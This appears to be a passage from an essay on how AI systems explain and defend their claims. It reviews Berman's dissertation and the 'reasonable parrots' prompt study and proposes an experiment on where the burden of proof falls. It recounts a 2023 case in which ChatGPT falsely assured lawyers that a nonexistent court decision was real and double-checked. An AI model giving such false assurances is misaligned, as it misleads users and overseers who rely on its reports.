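Berman's doctoral dissertation, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026), develops the approach. It opens with a tool the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to help decide what support a jobseeker gets. The tool lists ten factors behind each recommendation but doesn't show how they contributed, and caseworkers said they couldn't tell what had decided the outcome.

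Berman studied how medical experts explain their judgments, and how laypeople explain theirs in an experiment with AI assistance. He rewrote the conversations as if a computer had given the explanations, to see what abilities such a system would need. People often gave reasons but left some premises unstated. He then developed a method for generating similar explanations from a class of simple statistical models, and tried it in a workshop with orthopedic surgeons on decisions about spinal surgery. The results indicated that the surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly.

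The dissertation also includes a formal model of dialogue in which a system can signal that it has no answer to a question. A rule that requires a system to support a claim or retract it depends on this ability, because a system that always produces an answer will rarely retract. Berman lists evaluating the model as future work.

In a 2023 case, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had cited was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the decision could be found in legal databases, but the decision didn't exist. Under a dialogue protocol, that reply would count as support because it gives a reason for the claim, so an overseer would still need to check the databases.

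In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should argue with their users to make them think more critically. They sketch four characters, or "parrots": one questions starting points, one rebuts arguments, one offers alternatives, and one points out fallacies. They put the idea into a single prompt and tried it on ChatGPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with a user who wanted to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. All three models asked why the user needed one, though Llama used only two of the parrots.

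Musi and colleagues' position paper gives sample conversations but reports no trial with users. They want the parrots to support their claims with evidence, but the prompt doesn't require a parrot to support or withdraw a claim, and it includes no record of commitments. The parrots also mostly question the user, so in a payments review, the reviewer could end up answering questions while the claim about yen went undefended. A company could instead have the parrots question the system that wrote the change.

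Neither project compares different ways of assigning the burden between a person and an AI system. Berman's research questions concern how a system can explain its predictions, and the parrots are a design proposal. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers the same changes and the same AI replies, then telling a randomly chosen half that a change fails unless the system supports it and the other half that it passes unless they find a fault. They would have to count both the faulty changes each group accepted and the sound ones it rejected, because a group that rejected more of everything would also accept fewer faulty changes.
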